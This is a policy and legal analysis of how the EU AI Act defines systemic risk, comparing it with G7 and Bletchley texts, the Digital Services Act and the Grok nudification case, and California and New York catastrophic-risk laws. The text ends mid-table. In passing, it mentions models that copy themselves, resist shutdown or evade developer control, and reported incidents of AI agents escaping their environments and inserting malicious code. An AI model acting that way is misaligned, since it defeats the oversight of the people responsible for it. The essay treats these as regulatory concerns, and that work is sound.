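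The European Commission has changed its examples of systemic risk. In 2024, its questions and answers mentioned "harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale", citing recital 110. A revised version published after the third draft of the Code, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, gave only weapons development and loss of control as examples. Dropping the earlier examples fits the narrower focus of the Code's later drafts, but it is poor evidence that the Commission considers discrimination to be outside the definition, because the Commission wrote in a notice about the Guidelines that systemic risks include risks to fundamental rights.

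### The missing baseline

The level reading needs a baseline, and the Act doesn't provide one. A new model may be only slightly more dangerous than the best model of three months ago, but far more dangerous in almost every respect than a model from 2023. A provider could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same risk, depending on which older model it compared the new one with.

Hacker and colleagues also describe a "moving target problem", in which a model can lose its classification when better ones appear, even though its risks and uses haven't changed. They add that when progress plateaus and many models are about equally good, it becomes unclear which are the most advanced.

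A risk can also stop being specific to the frontier if models anyone can download become as helpful to attackers as frontier models, even though more people can then get that help and the public is in greater danger. One defence of this result is that duties on frontier developers achieve little against a danger that is already freely available. Hacker and colleagues want the legislature to keep this argument about where regulation is useful separate from the definition. They would define systemic risk without mentioning the frontier, and then openly limit the duties to certain models for practical reasons, such as sparing small companies or giving everyone a clear rule.

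Article 3(64) also doesn't specify whether a model has to be at the frontier in general or only in one field. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) examines ESM3, a model for designing proteins, and argues that it meets many of the criteria for systemic risk. The paper relies partly on the mention of biological weapons in recital 110. Such a model might be better than any chatbot at designing proteins and useless for most other tasks. A report in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, also written for the Joint Research Centre, proposes a statistical method that condenses the results of many benchmarks into a few scores. This method works well for models that are good at everything, but it could miss a model that excels in only one field.

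### Three harms under each reading

The table applies only the condition that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. A harm marked "yes" meets this condition but would still have to meet the conditions on market impact and spread.

| Harm | Category reading: only frontier models pose it | Level reading: it is markedly greater in frontier models | Shared-capability reading: frontier models have the capability |
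|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological weapon | No, because older models give some help | Yes, if frontier models give attackers significantly more help | Yes |
| Large-scale discrimination | No, because older models are biased too | Disputed: the evidence on bias is mixed, and wide use may not count | Yes |
| Sexualised deepfakes from an older image model | No, because the older model already makes them | Probably not, unless frontier models make the harm markedly worse | Yes, because frontier models also generate images |

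Help with a biological weapon is the clearest case for the level reading, but even this case depends on tests of how much more a frontier model helps than an older one. Showing only that the frontier model answers dangerous questions correctly would not be enough, since the older model might answer them correctly too.

Discrimination is a harder case because Hacker and colleagues, reviewing research on bias, find no simple trend with model size. Training with feedback can reduce some explicit bias in larger models, but implicit bias seems to increase with size in the Llama and GPT families. They still conclude that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk. Their main reasons are that companies use the most advanced models more widely, people trust these models more, and subtle biases persist.

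The argument from wide use is open to doubt. Röttger and colleagues attribute the same harm to the number of users and stress that a model doesn't have to be highly capable to cause it. One of their examples is a chatbot that reinforces gender stereotypes when people ask it for stories. A mediocre model with a hundred million users would do more of this harm than a brilliant one with a thousand. If popularity causes the harm, it is hard to call it specific to capabilities, especially since the definition mentions reach separately, as a cause of market impact. The argument from trust is better, since people may believe a model more because it is more capable, and then the capability does contribute to the harm.

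Hallucinations raise a similar difficulty, because they tend to become rarer as models improve. Hacker and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4, both now old models. The risk could be greater in frontier models only if their remaining errors were much more convincing, and Hacker and colleagues see at best "a narrow road" to counting hallucinations as a systemic risk.

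They are more confident about environmental damage, since the most advanced models use disproportionate amounts of energy. That seems too generous, because the damage depends on how much energy it takes to train and run the model and would be the same however capable the model was.

Sexualised deepfakes are the clearest example of harm that the level reading excludes. Hacker and colleagues cite "nudification", the use of image models to make fake nude pictures of real people, as a severe harm from models that are not at the frontier. An older model that does this well enough to humiliate someone is no less harmful because newer models exist. They also mention the sexualised images that the chatbot Grok produced in large numbers on X. Grok's developer competes at the frontier, but the harm came from making image generation easily available on a huge platform, and a less advanced model could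 have done much the same.

Even the shared-capability reading might not help the victims of the older image model, because that model's provider would have to assess the risk only if the model itself belonged to the systemic-risk class.

### Reach, harm and the "Union market"

The condition about the market begins with "having", which could grammatically refer to the risk, the capabilities or the models. The Code takes it to refer to the risk. A risk has no impact until it materialises, so the sensible reading is the one in the European Commission's Guidelines, that systemic risks "can have" a significant impact on the market.

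The words "due to" appear twice, once before the models' reach and once before the negative effects. Both phrases most naturally give possible causes of the market impact, so harm to public health counts because it affects the market. The harm could also be read as an alternative to market impact, which would make a risk to public health systemic whether or not it affected the market, but the wording doesn't support this well. Something has to be "due to" the negative effects, and it can hardly be the risk, since a risk doesn't result from its own consequences, so it must be the market impact.

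Specialists easily overlook the market-impact requirement. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* omits the reference to the market when quoting the definition. Hacker and colleagues leave the requirement out of their first summary of the definition's elements, but later write that "a separate market impact needs to be shown".

The Act doesn't define reach. Röttger and colleagues propose counting the people who interact directly with a model, for example those who send it more than a certain number of requests in a month. They exclude people who merely read an AI-written article or receive emails through an AI spam filter, because otherwise nearly every internet user would be within reach of every major model.

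Reach alone can't make a risk systemic, because a "risk" requires some possible harm, and that harm must be specific to high-impact capabilities. But when the market impact comes from reach, the harm doesn't have to affect one of the five listed interests. It might be purely commercial, for example if thousands of companies depended on one model and it failed.

The definition's combination of reach and capabilities causes a problem when the Commission puts a model in the systemic-risk class because of its impact. According to the Guidelines, a model without high-impact capabilities poses no systemic risk, so the provider of such a model would have to assess risks that, by definition, don't exist. The Commission's questions and answers avoid this problem by extending systemic risk to other models with "an equivalent impact" and accepting that less advanced models may qualify through reach.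 This is a sensible solution, but the Commission cites Article 3(65) for the "equivalent impact" wording, which actually comes from the classification rule in Article 51.

The phrase "actual or reasonably foreseeable" means that a provider can't ignore a harm just because it has not happened yet. Signatories of the Code agree to consider current trends in how models are adopted and developed when they identify risks. So if a provider's next model will probably be able to do something dangerous, the provider can't rely only on the current model's failure to do the same thing.

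The meaning of "Union market" is disputed, and Hacker and colleagues distinguish an economic and a broader reading. On the economic reading, a risk has to affect commercial interests, for instance by disrupting trade, employment or investment. The Act's legal basis supports this reading. The EU may legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and the AI Act rests largely on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which lets the EU harmonise national laws for the sake of the internal market. Article 3(10) of the Act also uses the term in a commercial sense, defining making a model available as supplying it "on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity".

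Hacker and colleagues prefer the broader reading. Drawing on scholarship that goes back to the economic historian Karl Polanyi, they argue that a market is more than a space for buying and selling because laws create and shape it. Fundamental rights are part of the legal order that makes up the Union market, so in their view a serious violation of those rights at scale can itself be an impact on the market. The definition and Article 1 give this reading some support. The definition names effects on fundamental rights as a possible cause of market impact, and Article 1 includes the protection of fundamental rights among the Act's aims.

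Article 114 does not require the economic reading. The Digital Services Act has the same legal basis, and its rules on systemic risk contain no market condition. A law can serve the internal market by giving all member states the same rules, even if every harm it addresses is non-economic. The weakness of the broader reading is that if harm to rights is automatically harm to the market, the words "Union market" require little more than a connection with the EU, and lawyers are usually reluctant to give words in a statute so little meaning. Hacker and colleagues would like the legislature to delete the market condition. Until then, they suggest that guidelines or a new recital explain that the impact need not be purely economic.

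The choice between the two readings hardly matters for the most serious harms. An engineered pandemic would close factories and borders, so it would affect the market under either reading. Large-scale discrimination can have economic effects too, because biased hiring software keeps people out of jobs they would do well and biased credit scoring restricts their access to capital. The choice matters more for harms to dignity or democratic debate. Sexualised deepfakes could harm thousands of people without any obvious effect on trade, and a provider relying on the economic reading could argue that the risk is not systemic. The Guidelines and the Code repeat the phrase "Union market" without choosing between the two readings.

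### Spread across the value chain

The Act doesn't define "value chain" either. Hacker and colleagues describe spread along it as vertical, from a model into the products that companies build on it. They contrast this with the horizontal spread of content among users of a platform. If a leading language model is biased, software built on it for hiring, lending and content moderation can inherit the bias. A rejected job applicant may then face the same bias again when applying for a loan from an unrelated company.

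The definition does not make clear what must be able to spread. The words "that can be propagated" follow the list of negative effects, so they could apply to those effects. In that case, a risk that affects the market only through reach would not need to meet the condition. The Code applies the words to the market impact ("said impact can be propagated"). Hacker and colleagues apply them to the risk, and when they quote the definition they insert an "and" that makes this reading clearer than it is in the official text.

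The difference matters for the drafting history's example of a model that only a few laboratories use but that could help one of them release a dangerous virus. The illness would spread by infection and the economic damage through closed businesses and interrupted trade, not from the model's provider through its customers. The dangerous capability could spread that way if the provider sold the model more widely or other companies built it into their products, so it makes most sense to read the words as describing the risk. The condition is only that the risk *can* spread, which answers a provider who might object that nothing spreads "at scale" among a handful of laboratories. The Code's list of risk sources includes release strategies and the theft of a model, either of which could quickly turn a few users into many.

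Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, but a strict reading of the value-chain condition would also exclude dangers that arise before a model has any customers. Recital 110 mentions models that make copies of themselves, and such a model could spread across computer networks without any company passing it on. The legislature evidently wanted providers to consider these dangers, so the condition can't be hard to meet for a model that its provider intends to release.

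## The severe harms named in the recitals and in EU policy documents

Article 3(65) lists the interests that a systemic risk can damage, such as public health and public security, but not the events that would damage them. Recital 110 gives examples. The first of its three sentences describes broad effects on society, the second lists factors that influence systemic risk, and the third lists dangers that "international approaches" had already identified.

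### Broad effects and risk factors

The first sentence of recital 110 of the AI Act lists major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health and safety, negative effects on democratic processes and on public and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. The list is open, because systemic risks "include, but are not limited to" these effects.

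Only some of the listed harms have to be severe. An accident has to be "major" and the consequences for health "serious", but any foreseeable negative effect on democratic processes is enough. Economic security is listed even though it isn't one of the five interests in Article 3(65). If a model caused a run on a bank, the Commission would probably have to treat this as harm to public security or to society as a whole, unless the model's reach had already caused the impact on the market.

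According to the second sentence, systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach and can arise at any point in its life. Other factors influence them: misuse, the model's reliability, fairness and security, its autonomy, its access to tools, the types of input and output it combines, how its provider releases it, and whether its guardrails can be removed. Guardrails are protections, such as trained refusals and filters, that stop a model from helping with harmful requests.

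Most of these factors have little to do with how capable the model is. Suppose two companies have equally capable models. One runs its model on its own servers and filters the answers, while the other lets anyone download the model and retrain it until it stops refusing harmful requests. Under the recital, the second model poses the greater risk, so a provider can't determine the size of a systemic risk from a benchmark score. Because the recital refers to the model's whole life, it also covers dangers before release, such as theft.

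### The list taken from the G7

The third sentence doesn't name its sources, but most of it comes from the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The G7 is a group of seven large industrial democracies, and the EU takes part in its meetings. The European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023) gives the publication date as 30 October 2023, which was during the final negotiations on the AI Act. The code is voluntary. Developers who endorse it commit to paying attention, "as appropriate", to seven kinds of risk when they test their systems.

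The recital repeats even the slips in the G7 list. Both texts omit the comma in "design acquisition" and refer to "an entire domain activity". But the EU's drafters made some changes beyond removing the G7's references to AI systems.

| Danger | What recital 110 kept from the G7 list | What it dropped or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Lower barriers to developing, acquiring or using weapons | Dropped "non-state actors"; weapons became one example |
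| Cyberattack | Help with finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Dropped the reminder that these capabilities also have defensive uses |
| Tools and physical systems | Control of physical systems, interference with critical infrastructure | Dropped the heading "Risks to health and/or Safety" |
| Self-replication | Models that copy themselves or train other models | No change |
| Bias | Harmful bias and discrimination | Dropped violations of other laws, including data protection law |
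| Disinformation and privacy | Both dangers, and the threat to democratic values and human rights | Reversed the order, so that the threat now qualifies the two dangers |
| Chain reaction | An event that could affect "up to an entire city" | No change |
| Misuse and loss of control | Not in the G7 list | Added |

A small change in the recital widens the CBRN item. The G7 text concerned lower barriers to weapons, especially for non-state actors such as terrorist groups, which lack the laboratories and staff of a government programme. The recital puts "including" before weapons development, which makes weapons only one example. The wording could also cover an amateur who cultures a dangerous microbe with a model's help and accidentally lets it escape. The Code's version refers to "attacks or accidents", so it evidently covers such cases too.

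Dropping the sentence on defensive uses has a limited effect. A model that finds security holes helps people who repair software as well as those who attack it, and a provider can still argue this when estimating the likelihood of harm. The Code also partly restores the point by listing the "offence-defence balance" among the sources of systemic risk.

The two items on society are narrower in the recital than in the G7 text. The G7 gave disinformation as one example of a threat to democratic values, while the recital lists disinformation and harm to privacy as the dangers themselves. That item therefore wouldn't cover a group that used AI to seize power by other means. The recital's first sentence does cover that case, because it includes any negative effect on democratic processes.

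The recital also treats the whole list as examples of systemic risk, whereas the G7 code asks developers to address "these risks, in particular systemic risks", which implies that only some of the seven are systemic. The code doesn't define the term, but it shows that governments were already using it before the Council presidency wrote its first definition in late November.

The added item, on misuse and loss of control, almost certainly comes from *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which governments adopted at a British summit two days after the G7 published its code. The declaration warns of "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and the recital uses the same words. Alignment here means that a model pursues what people want it to. The G7 list included nothing on this except self-replication,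 so without the declaration the recital would have covered loss of human control over AI much less.

G7 leaders promised to review and update their code, in a statement reproduced by GovInfo (2023). Recital 110 can't change in step with it, since only a new law can amend the Act. But the recital's third sentence refers to what international approaches have identified "so far", which allows for later work. The drafters of the EU's Code relied on this when they set the four risks that every signatory must assess. The chapter published by the European Commission bases those risks partly on "international approaches" and cites the recital.

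### What a recital can do in a dispute

The Court of Justice settled the legal status of recitals before the AI Act. In *Casa Fleischhandel* (1989), it held that a recital can help interpret a legal rule but cannot itself be one. In *Nilsson* (1998), it held that a preamble has no binding legal force and cannot justify departing from the act's provisions. Later judgments, such as *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005), added that a preamble also cannot justify interpreting those provisions in a way clearly contrary to their wording.

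Within those limits, a recital can help decide a case. *Ziolkowski* (2011) concerned a directive that gave EU citizens a permanent right of residence in another member state after they had "resided legally" there for five years. The directive didn't define the phrase. The Court used the recitals, among other things, to determine the directive's purpose and concluded that the residence had to meet the directive's conditions. Years spent in Germany under German law alone, without meeting those conditions, did not count.

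Article 3(65) contains similarly open words. A provider might argue that "safety" means protection from product accidents, so a model that resists being shut down poses no risk to safety until it injures somebody. The Commission could answer that the legislature had such models in mind, because recital 110 mentions issues of control and self-replication. That answer should succeed because it uses the recital to choose among possible meanings of "safety". The Commission could not use the recital to add a harm unrelated to high-impact capabilities, because the article expressly requires that link.

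Whether specialised biological models can count as general-purpose AI models is disputed. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* accepts that recital 99 points towards language models, but argues that recital 110's reference to weapons development suggests the legislature was thinking more broadly. It is reasonable to use a recital this way, but the inference is weak. A chatbot can also lower the barriers to weapons development by explaining a laboratory method, so the passage makes sense even if the drafters never thought about protein models. A recital about risk also can't show that a protein model has the "significant generality" that Article 3(63) requires of a general-purpose model.

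The recitals may also matter in compensation cases. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on developers' responsibility for the damage that advanced AI could cause, calls them "nonbinding but clarifying" and uses the Act's risk categories to consider how EU courts will approach liability. The recitals could plausibly make it harder for a developer whose model helped someone build a weapon to argue that nobody had foreseen the danger, because the preamble of a law addressed to developers names it. Compensation claims would have to rest on national law or the EU's product liability rules, because the Commission has withdrawn its proposal for an AI Liability Directive.

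### "Catastrophic", "existential" and "extinction"

None of these three words appears in Article 3(65), recital 110 or the Code's Safety and Security chapter. The largest unit of harm in the recital is an "entire city", in the item on chain reactions. This isn't an upper limit, because the list is open and the same item refers to an "entire community" of no stated size. Taken literally, a city is a modest scale for a list that also includes biological weapons, since a pandemic would spread beyond one city.

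The Code comes closer in substance. One of its contributing characteristics is that a risk may be "permanently irreversible", which would be true of human extinction and also of much smaller losses. The Code describes loss of control as humans no longer being able to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The chapter also invokes the precautionary principle for systemic risks that science can't yet assess completely. Policymakers usually take this approach to disasters that have never happened, but the chapter has no term for such a disaster.

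EU politicians have used stronger language than EU law, especially in the second half of 2026.

### Statements by EU institutions in 2026

On 12 November 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution that takes nuclear non-proliferation as the model for an international agreement on technologies that could affect security and society worldwide. The vote was 405 to 133 with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). The comparison is a strong one, since the nuclear regime rests on the idea that some technologies are too dangerous to spread freely and that inspectors must check what states do with them. But it was one item in a long resolution that dealt mostly with elections, public administration and the EU institutions' own use of AI. The European Parliament's *The Institutional aspects of AI* (2026)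 had already announced an April meeting where members of national parliaments would discuss a possible international convention.

The resolution states Parliament's opinion and has no legal effect on providers. The EU could negotiate such an agreement only if the Council authorised it.

Three weeks before the vote, Parliament debated the global governance of AI, and several members compared the potential risks to those of nuclear weapons. According to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026), the German Green Sergey Lagodinsky wanted a "strategic AI restraint treaty" that would include the United States and China. Axel Voss, a German conservative, proposed inspections modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, with mandatory tests before AI systems enter the market. But Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, said that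 the Greens and Socialists lived on a "different planet" if they wanted more rules while European developers were losing ground to American and Chinese ones.

The Commission's reply in the debate was much more reserved. Jozef Síkela, the commissioner for international partnerships, pointed to existing forums, such as the G7 and the network of national AI safety institutes, and offered more joint work on evaluating and verifying models. None of these speeches has legal effect.

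Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had been blunter than Síkela a month earlier, in her State of the Union address on 16 September 2026. She warned of hacking "on a level we never thought possible" with the help of advanced models, and of the increasing danger from models that improve themselves. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) reports that she referred to recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped their environments and inserted malicious code. She wanted Europe to "pace the frontier" and planned to invite the leading American laboratories to discuss the risks. Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reports that she wanted to pace the development of frontier models because of "their disruptive potential". In the passages these reports quote, she described grave dangers but did not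 call them catastrophic.

Von der Leyen's first warning matches recital 110, which lists offensive cyber capabilities. Her second fits less well, because the recital mentions models that train other models but not models that improve themselves. The Code does name self-improvement as a possible cause of loss of control. The speech creates no duties and is poor evidence of what the legislature meant the recital to cover, because she gave it two years after the Act became law and spoke for only one of the institutions that negotiated it. It may still affect which risks her officials examine first.

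Some listeners distrusted the president's language. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute complained that the president had copied the "pace the frontier" rhetoric of Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, "almost wholesale". The AI Office supervises Anthropic's models, so it is fair to ask who is shaping the Commission's view of the danger. That view could still be right, and Amodei's warnings are about his own industry.

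### The vocabulary of 2023

In her State of the Union address of September 2023, before the Act was finished, Commission President von der Leyen quoted a statement by AI researchers and executives that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority. The speech had no legal effect, but it shows that the Act's milder wording was not due to the Commission being unaware of the concern.

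Seven weeks later the EU joined 28 countries in the Bletchley Declaration, which contains the clearest use of "catastrophic" in any EU-endorsed text. According to the declaration, there is "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most significant capabilities of frontier models. Fortune (2023) quoted a version of the British government's draft with "significant, even catastrophic, harm" from the "most dangerous capabilities". Governments therefore kept "catastrophic" and strengthened "significant" harm to "serious", but softened "dangerous" capabilities to "significant".

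The declaration is a non-binding political statement. Its signatories "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage", and each country may classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws.

It is nonetheless closely related to the AI Act. The sentence on misuse and control that went into recital 110 stands only three sentences before the one on catastrophic harm, so whoever borrowed the first had the second in front of them. The declaration also describes frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities is nearly the same. The Council presidency moved to this standard between mid-October and the end of November, and Spain, which held the presidency, attended the summit. The timing doesn't prove that the drafters took the phrase from Bletchley, but the two texts clearly concern much the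 same models. (The declaration goes further in one respect, because it also covers some specialised AI with harmful capabilities, and a protein-design model could be an example.)

The drafters' reason for leaving out "catastrophic" is unknown. The simplest explanation is that they copied most of the list from the G7 code, which doesn't contain the word.

### Does the milder wording cover catastrophe or dilute it?

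The legal wording covers catastrophe. Article 3(65) sets no upper limit on harm, and the recital names the main ways people fear AI could cause mass casualties, including weapons, attacks on infrastructure and loss of control. Providers also cannot ignore an outcome merely because it is unlikely, since risk under the Act includes severity.

The Act's use of "systemic" rather than "catastrophic" has an advantage. If the Act applied only to catastrophic risk, a provider could argue that it had nothing to assess because its model might help to kill dozens of people but not thousands. Some US state laws set thresholds by number of deaths or amount of damage, which is clearer but can lead to arguments about whether a scenario meets them. The EU's wording requires providers to examine smaller disasters too, which are often the best evidence that larger ones are possible.

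Researchers have read the Act's term "systemic risk" as including extreme harms. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) used the Act's definition and recital 110 as the starting point for a literature search, and also drew search terms from papers that used other expressions for large-scale harm. *Catastrophic Liability* uses "catastrophic" in its title and "systemic risk" in its legal analysis.

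The objection that the wording dilutes attention has merit, because the recital puts nuclear weapons and discriminatory content in one paragraph without indicating which matters more. A company with few safety staff could spend most of their time on the harms that are easiest to measure, such as biased answers, and still cite the recital in its defence. The third sentence, which lists most of the extreme dangers, is also the most tentatively worded of the three, since it only reports that others have seen a "need to pay attention" to them.

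*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) shows how easily a summary of the Act can omit an extreme risk. The researchers gave participants four categories of systemic risk drawn from the Act: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, CBRN and other serious health risks, and harmful bias. The categories had equal standing, and none covered loss of control, although recital 110 mentions both control and self-replication. This is a single example, and any summary has to leave something out, but the researchers were specialists working directly from the Act. They would have been less likely to omit loss of control if the Act had singled out the worst outcomes.

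A stronger word in the recital would not by itself have helped regulators. After the 2026 speech, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still lacked, among other things, "clear red lines" and an answer to what Europe will do if nobody can show that a system remains under meaningful human control. Those are demands for rules on when a company must stop, and the legislature could write such rules whether or not the recital used the word "catastrophic".

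The Code solves much of the problem of priorities for the companies that sign it. CBRN, loss of control and cyber offence are three of the four risks that signatories must always assess, and the depth of each assessment must be proportionate to the risk. A provider that has not signed the Code has only the Act, whose recital does not rank the risks, until the Commission tells it that its priorities are wrong.

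## How the definition differs from those in platform, financial and US state law

The phrase "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it means the risk that trouble at one institution will bring down others. Suppose a bank fails while it owes money to three other banks. Those three lose money, and depositors who can't tell which banks are sound withdraw their money from all of them. To raise cash, the banks sell similar assets at the same time, so prices fall, and banks that never dealt with the first one lose money too.

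Hacker and colleagues trace the idea of systemic risk from studies of the bank runs of the 1930s to a 1990 report for central banks and a 1998 EU directive on payment and securities settlement. After the 2008 financial crisis, the EU included a definition in Article 2(c) of the regulation on the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors the financial system as a whole. The article defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could have serious negative consequences for the internal market and the real economy. It adds that any type of financial intermediary, market or infrastructure may be systemically important to some degree.

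The definition contains no figure for losses and no list of firms. The ESRB does not need either because it issues warnings and recommendations rather than imposing duties on individual banks.

Like this definition, the AI Act's refers to the market, and it requires that a risk can spread at scale along the value chain, much as losses spread between banks. But in finance the danger comes largely from the connections between institutions, so a badly run bank that nobody has lent to is a problem mainly for its owners and customers. Under the AI Act, the risk has to come from what the most advanced models can do, so a model that could help a terrorist make a pathogen can pose a systemic risk even if no company depends on it.

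### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) uses the phrase without defining it. Article 34 instead tells the largest platforms and search engines to assess four categories of systemic risk:

- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being

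The risk can come from the design or functioning of the service and its related systems, or from how people use it. Under Article 33, the duties apply to companies whose services have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The law sets no numerical threshold for the harm itself, although a recital emphasises content that spreads rapidly and widely.

A platform stays covered for as long as it keeps its users, however old its technology is, whereas an AI model can lose its status under the AI Act because a competitor launches something better. This is one reason Hacker and colleagues think the older law handles systemic risk better. Other scholars whose work they review object that an open list without a core definition invites political pressure and bargaining by the platforms.

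The categories are also wider than they look. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta did not properly assess or reduce the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, which exposed users to severe financial losses. Article 34 doesn't mention people's savings, so the case presumably depends on the category of illegal content. The Commission says Meta did not properly assess the risk's severity and probability, which are the two factors in the AI Act's definition of risk. Assessments by platforms and model providers should therefore have a similar structure, even though the lists of harms differ.

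### Grok and other models inside platforms

A model built into a large platform can fall under both laws. The best-known example is Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that is part of the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, many X users had Grok alter photographs of real people so that they appeared undressed. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children alone, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

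On 26 January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into X under Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) summarises these articles as duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) names three risks: illegal content, gender-based violence, and serious harm to physical and mental well-being. The Commission is also examining whether X sent it a special risk report before adding Grok's functions, as platforms must when a new function critically affects their risks.

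The case was still undecided in early December 2026, according to Vergnolle. The EU has already fined X €120 million under the DSA for other breaches, including misleading blue checkmarks. X is challenging that fine in the EU's General Court, and the US government has applied to support it (Cook and Chan (2026), *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). Virginia and Oregon sued over the Grok images in November (Barmann (2026), *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*).

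Vergnolle found that X had not assessed Grok in any of the three annual risk reports it had published. In one, X classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. That seems right for the Grok that replies to posts on X, since Article 34 expressly covers related systems, but it is less obvious for Grok's separate app, which people can use without opening X.

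Recital 118 of the AI Act addresses the overlap with the Digital Services Act (DSA). If a model is embedded in a very large platform or search engine, the corresponding duties under the AI Act are presumed to be met, unless "significant systemic risks" that the DSA does not cover emerge in the model. This avoids duplicate work on risks such as election disinformation, which a platform must already assess. The presumption should not extend to biological weapons risks, because a platform's assessment of its feeds and posts is a poor test of whether a model can guide someone through a laboratory procedure.

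The Grok case shows a weakness in the presumption, which makes sense only if the platform has assessed the model. Read literally, the recital makes an exception only for risks the DSA doesn't cover, and the DSA clearly covers sexualised images. The presumption would therefore hold even though X failed to assess Grok. The better reading is that a company can't rely on an assessment nobody carried out. The Commission could adopt that reading because a recital can't override the duties in Article 55.

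Hacker and colleagues think recital 118 can work only if companies assess the model and the platform together. The platform would examine how AI changes its existing risks, and the model's provider would examine what happens when a platform spreads the model's output to millions of people. Both would also look for risks that arise only when the model and platform are combined. For instance, a search engine that puts AI answers above its results can turn a model's occasional errors into large-scale misinformation.

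The 2026 Omnibus clarified who investigates such combinations. Under recital 32, reprinted in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Commission supervises AI systems embedded in very large platforms or search engines. The DSA risk assessment, mitigation measures and audit are the "first point of entry" for assessing these systems, but the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act and enforce it afterwards. The Commission's DSA staff may ask the AI Office for its opinion, but they can use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, which a company under investigation has little reason to do.

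The Omnibus also added to the AI Act a ban on AI "nudification", which has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Providers may not market AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic, non-consensual intimate images of identifiable people. Under recital 12, the ban also covers a system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of annual turnover, according to Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026).

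This ban applies regardless of a model's capabilities, so it covers a crude app built on an old image model as well as Grok. It therefore covers a harm that the definition of systemic risk probably leaves out. Enforcement may be uneven at first, because national authorities supervise most of these apps. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament were concerned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for it.

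A nudification app with 100,000 users is far too small for the DSA's rules on systemic risk, and its victims needed a different rule. X already had duties under the DSA, so in its case it is fair to ask, as Vergnolle does, whether the EU needed another prohibition when it had not yet enforced the rules it had.

### "Catastrophic risk" in California and New York

Two US states have put numbers into their definitions. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

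- gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

A frontier model is one trained using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold at which the AI Act presumes high-impact capabilities. The heaviest duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million.

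New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on changes to bring it closer to California's law. Amendments in 2026 replaced "critical harm" with a definition of catastrophic risk that largely copies California's, including its threshold of more than 50 people. Many summaries still give the outdated figure of 100. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

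These definitions exclude discrimination, disinformation and damage to democracy, however widespread. California's definition also excludes a risk of killing 40 people. A California developer can therefore concentrate on a few extreme scenarios, whereas a provider under the AI Act must also consider fundamental rights and society as a whole.

California's law is also more precise about what to compare a model with. It excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, so the baseline is roughly what a person could find in libraries and on ordinary websites. The AI Act doesn't state a baseline, but the most convincing reading of "specific" is that a model should be compared with less advanced models. The two laws could therefore lead to opposite results for dangerous instructions that any freely downloadable model can provide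 but no website does. The instructions could still count in California, while in the EU a provider could argue that the risk is no longer specific to the most advanced models.

### The definitions side by side

| Law | Source of the risk | Who is covered | Harms that count | Numerical threshold |
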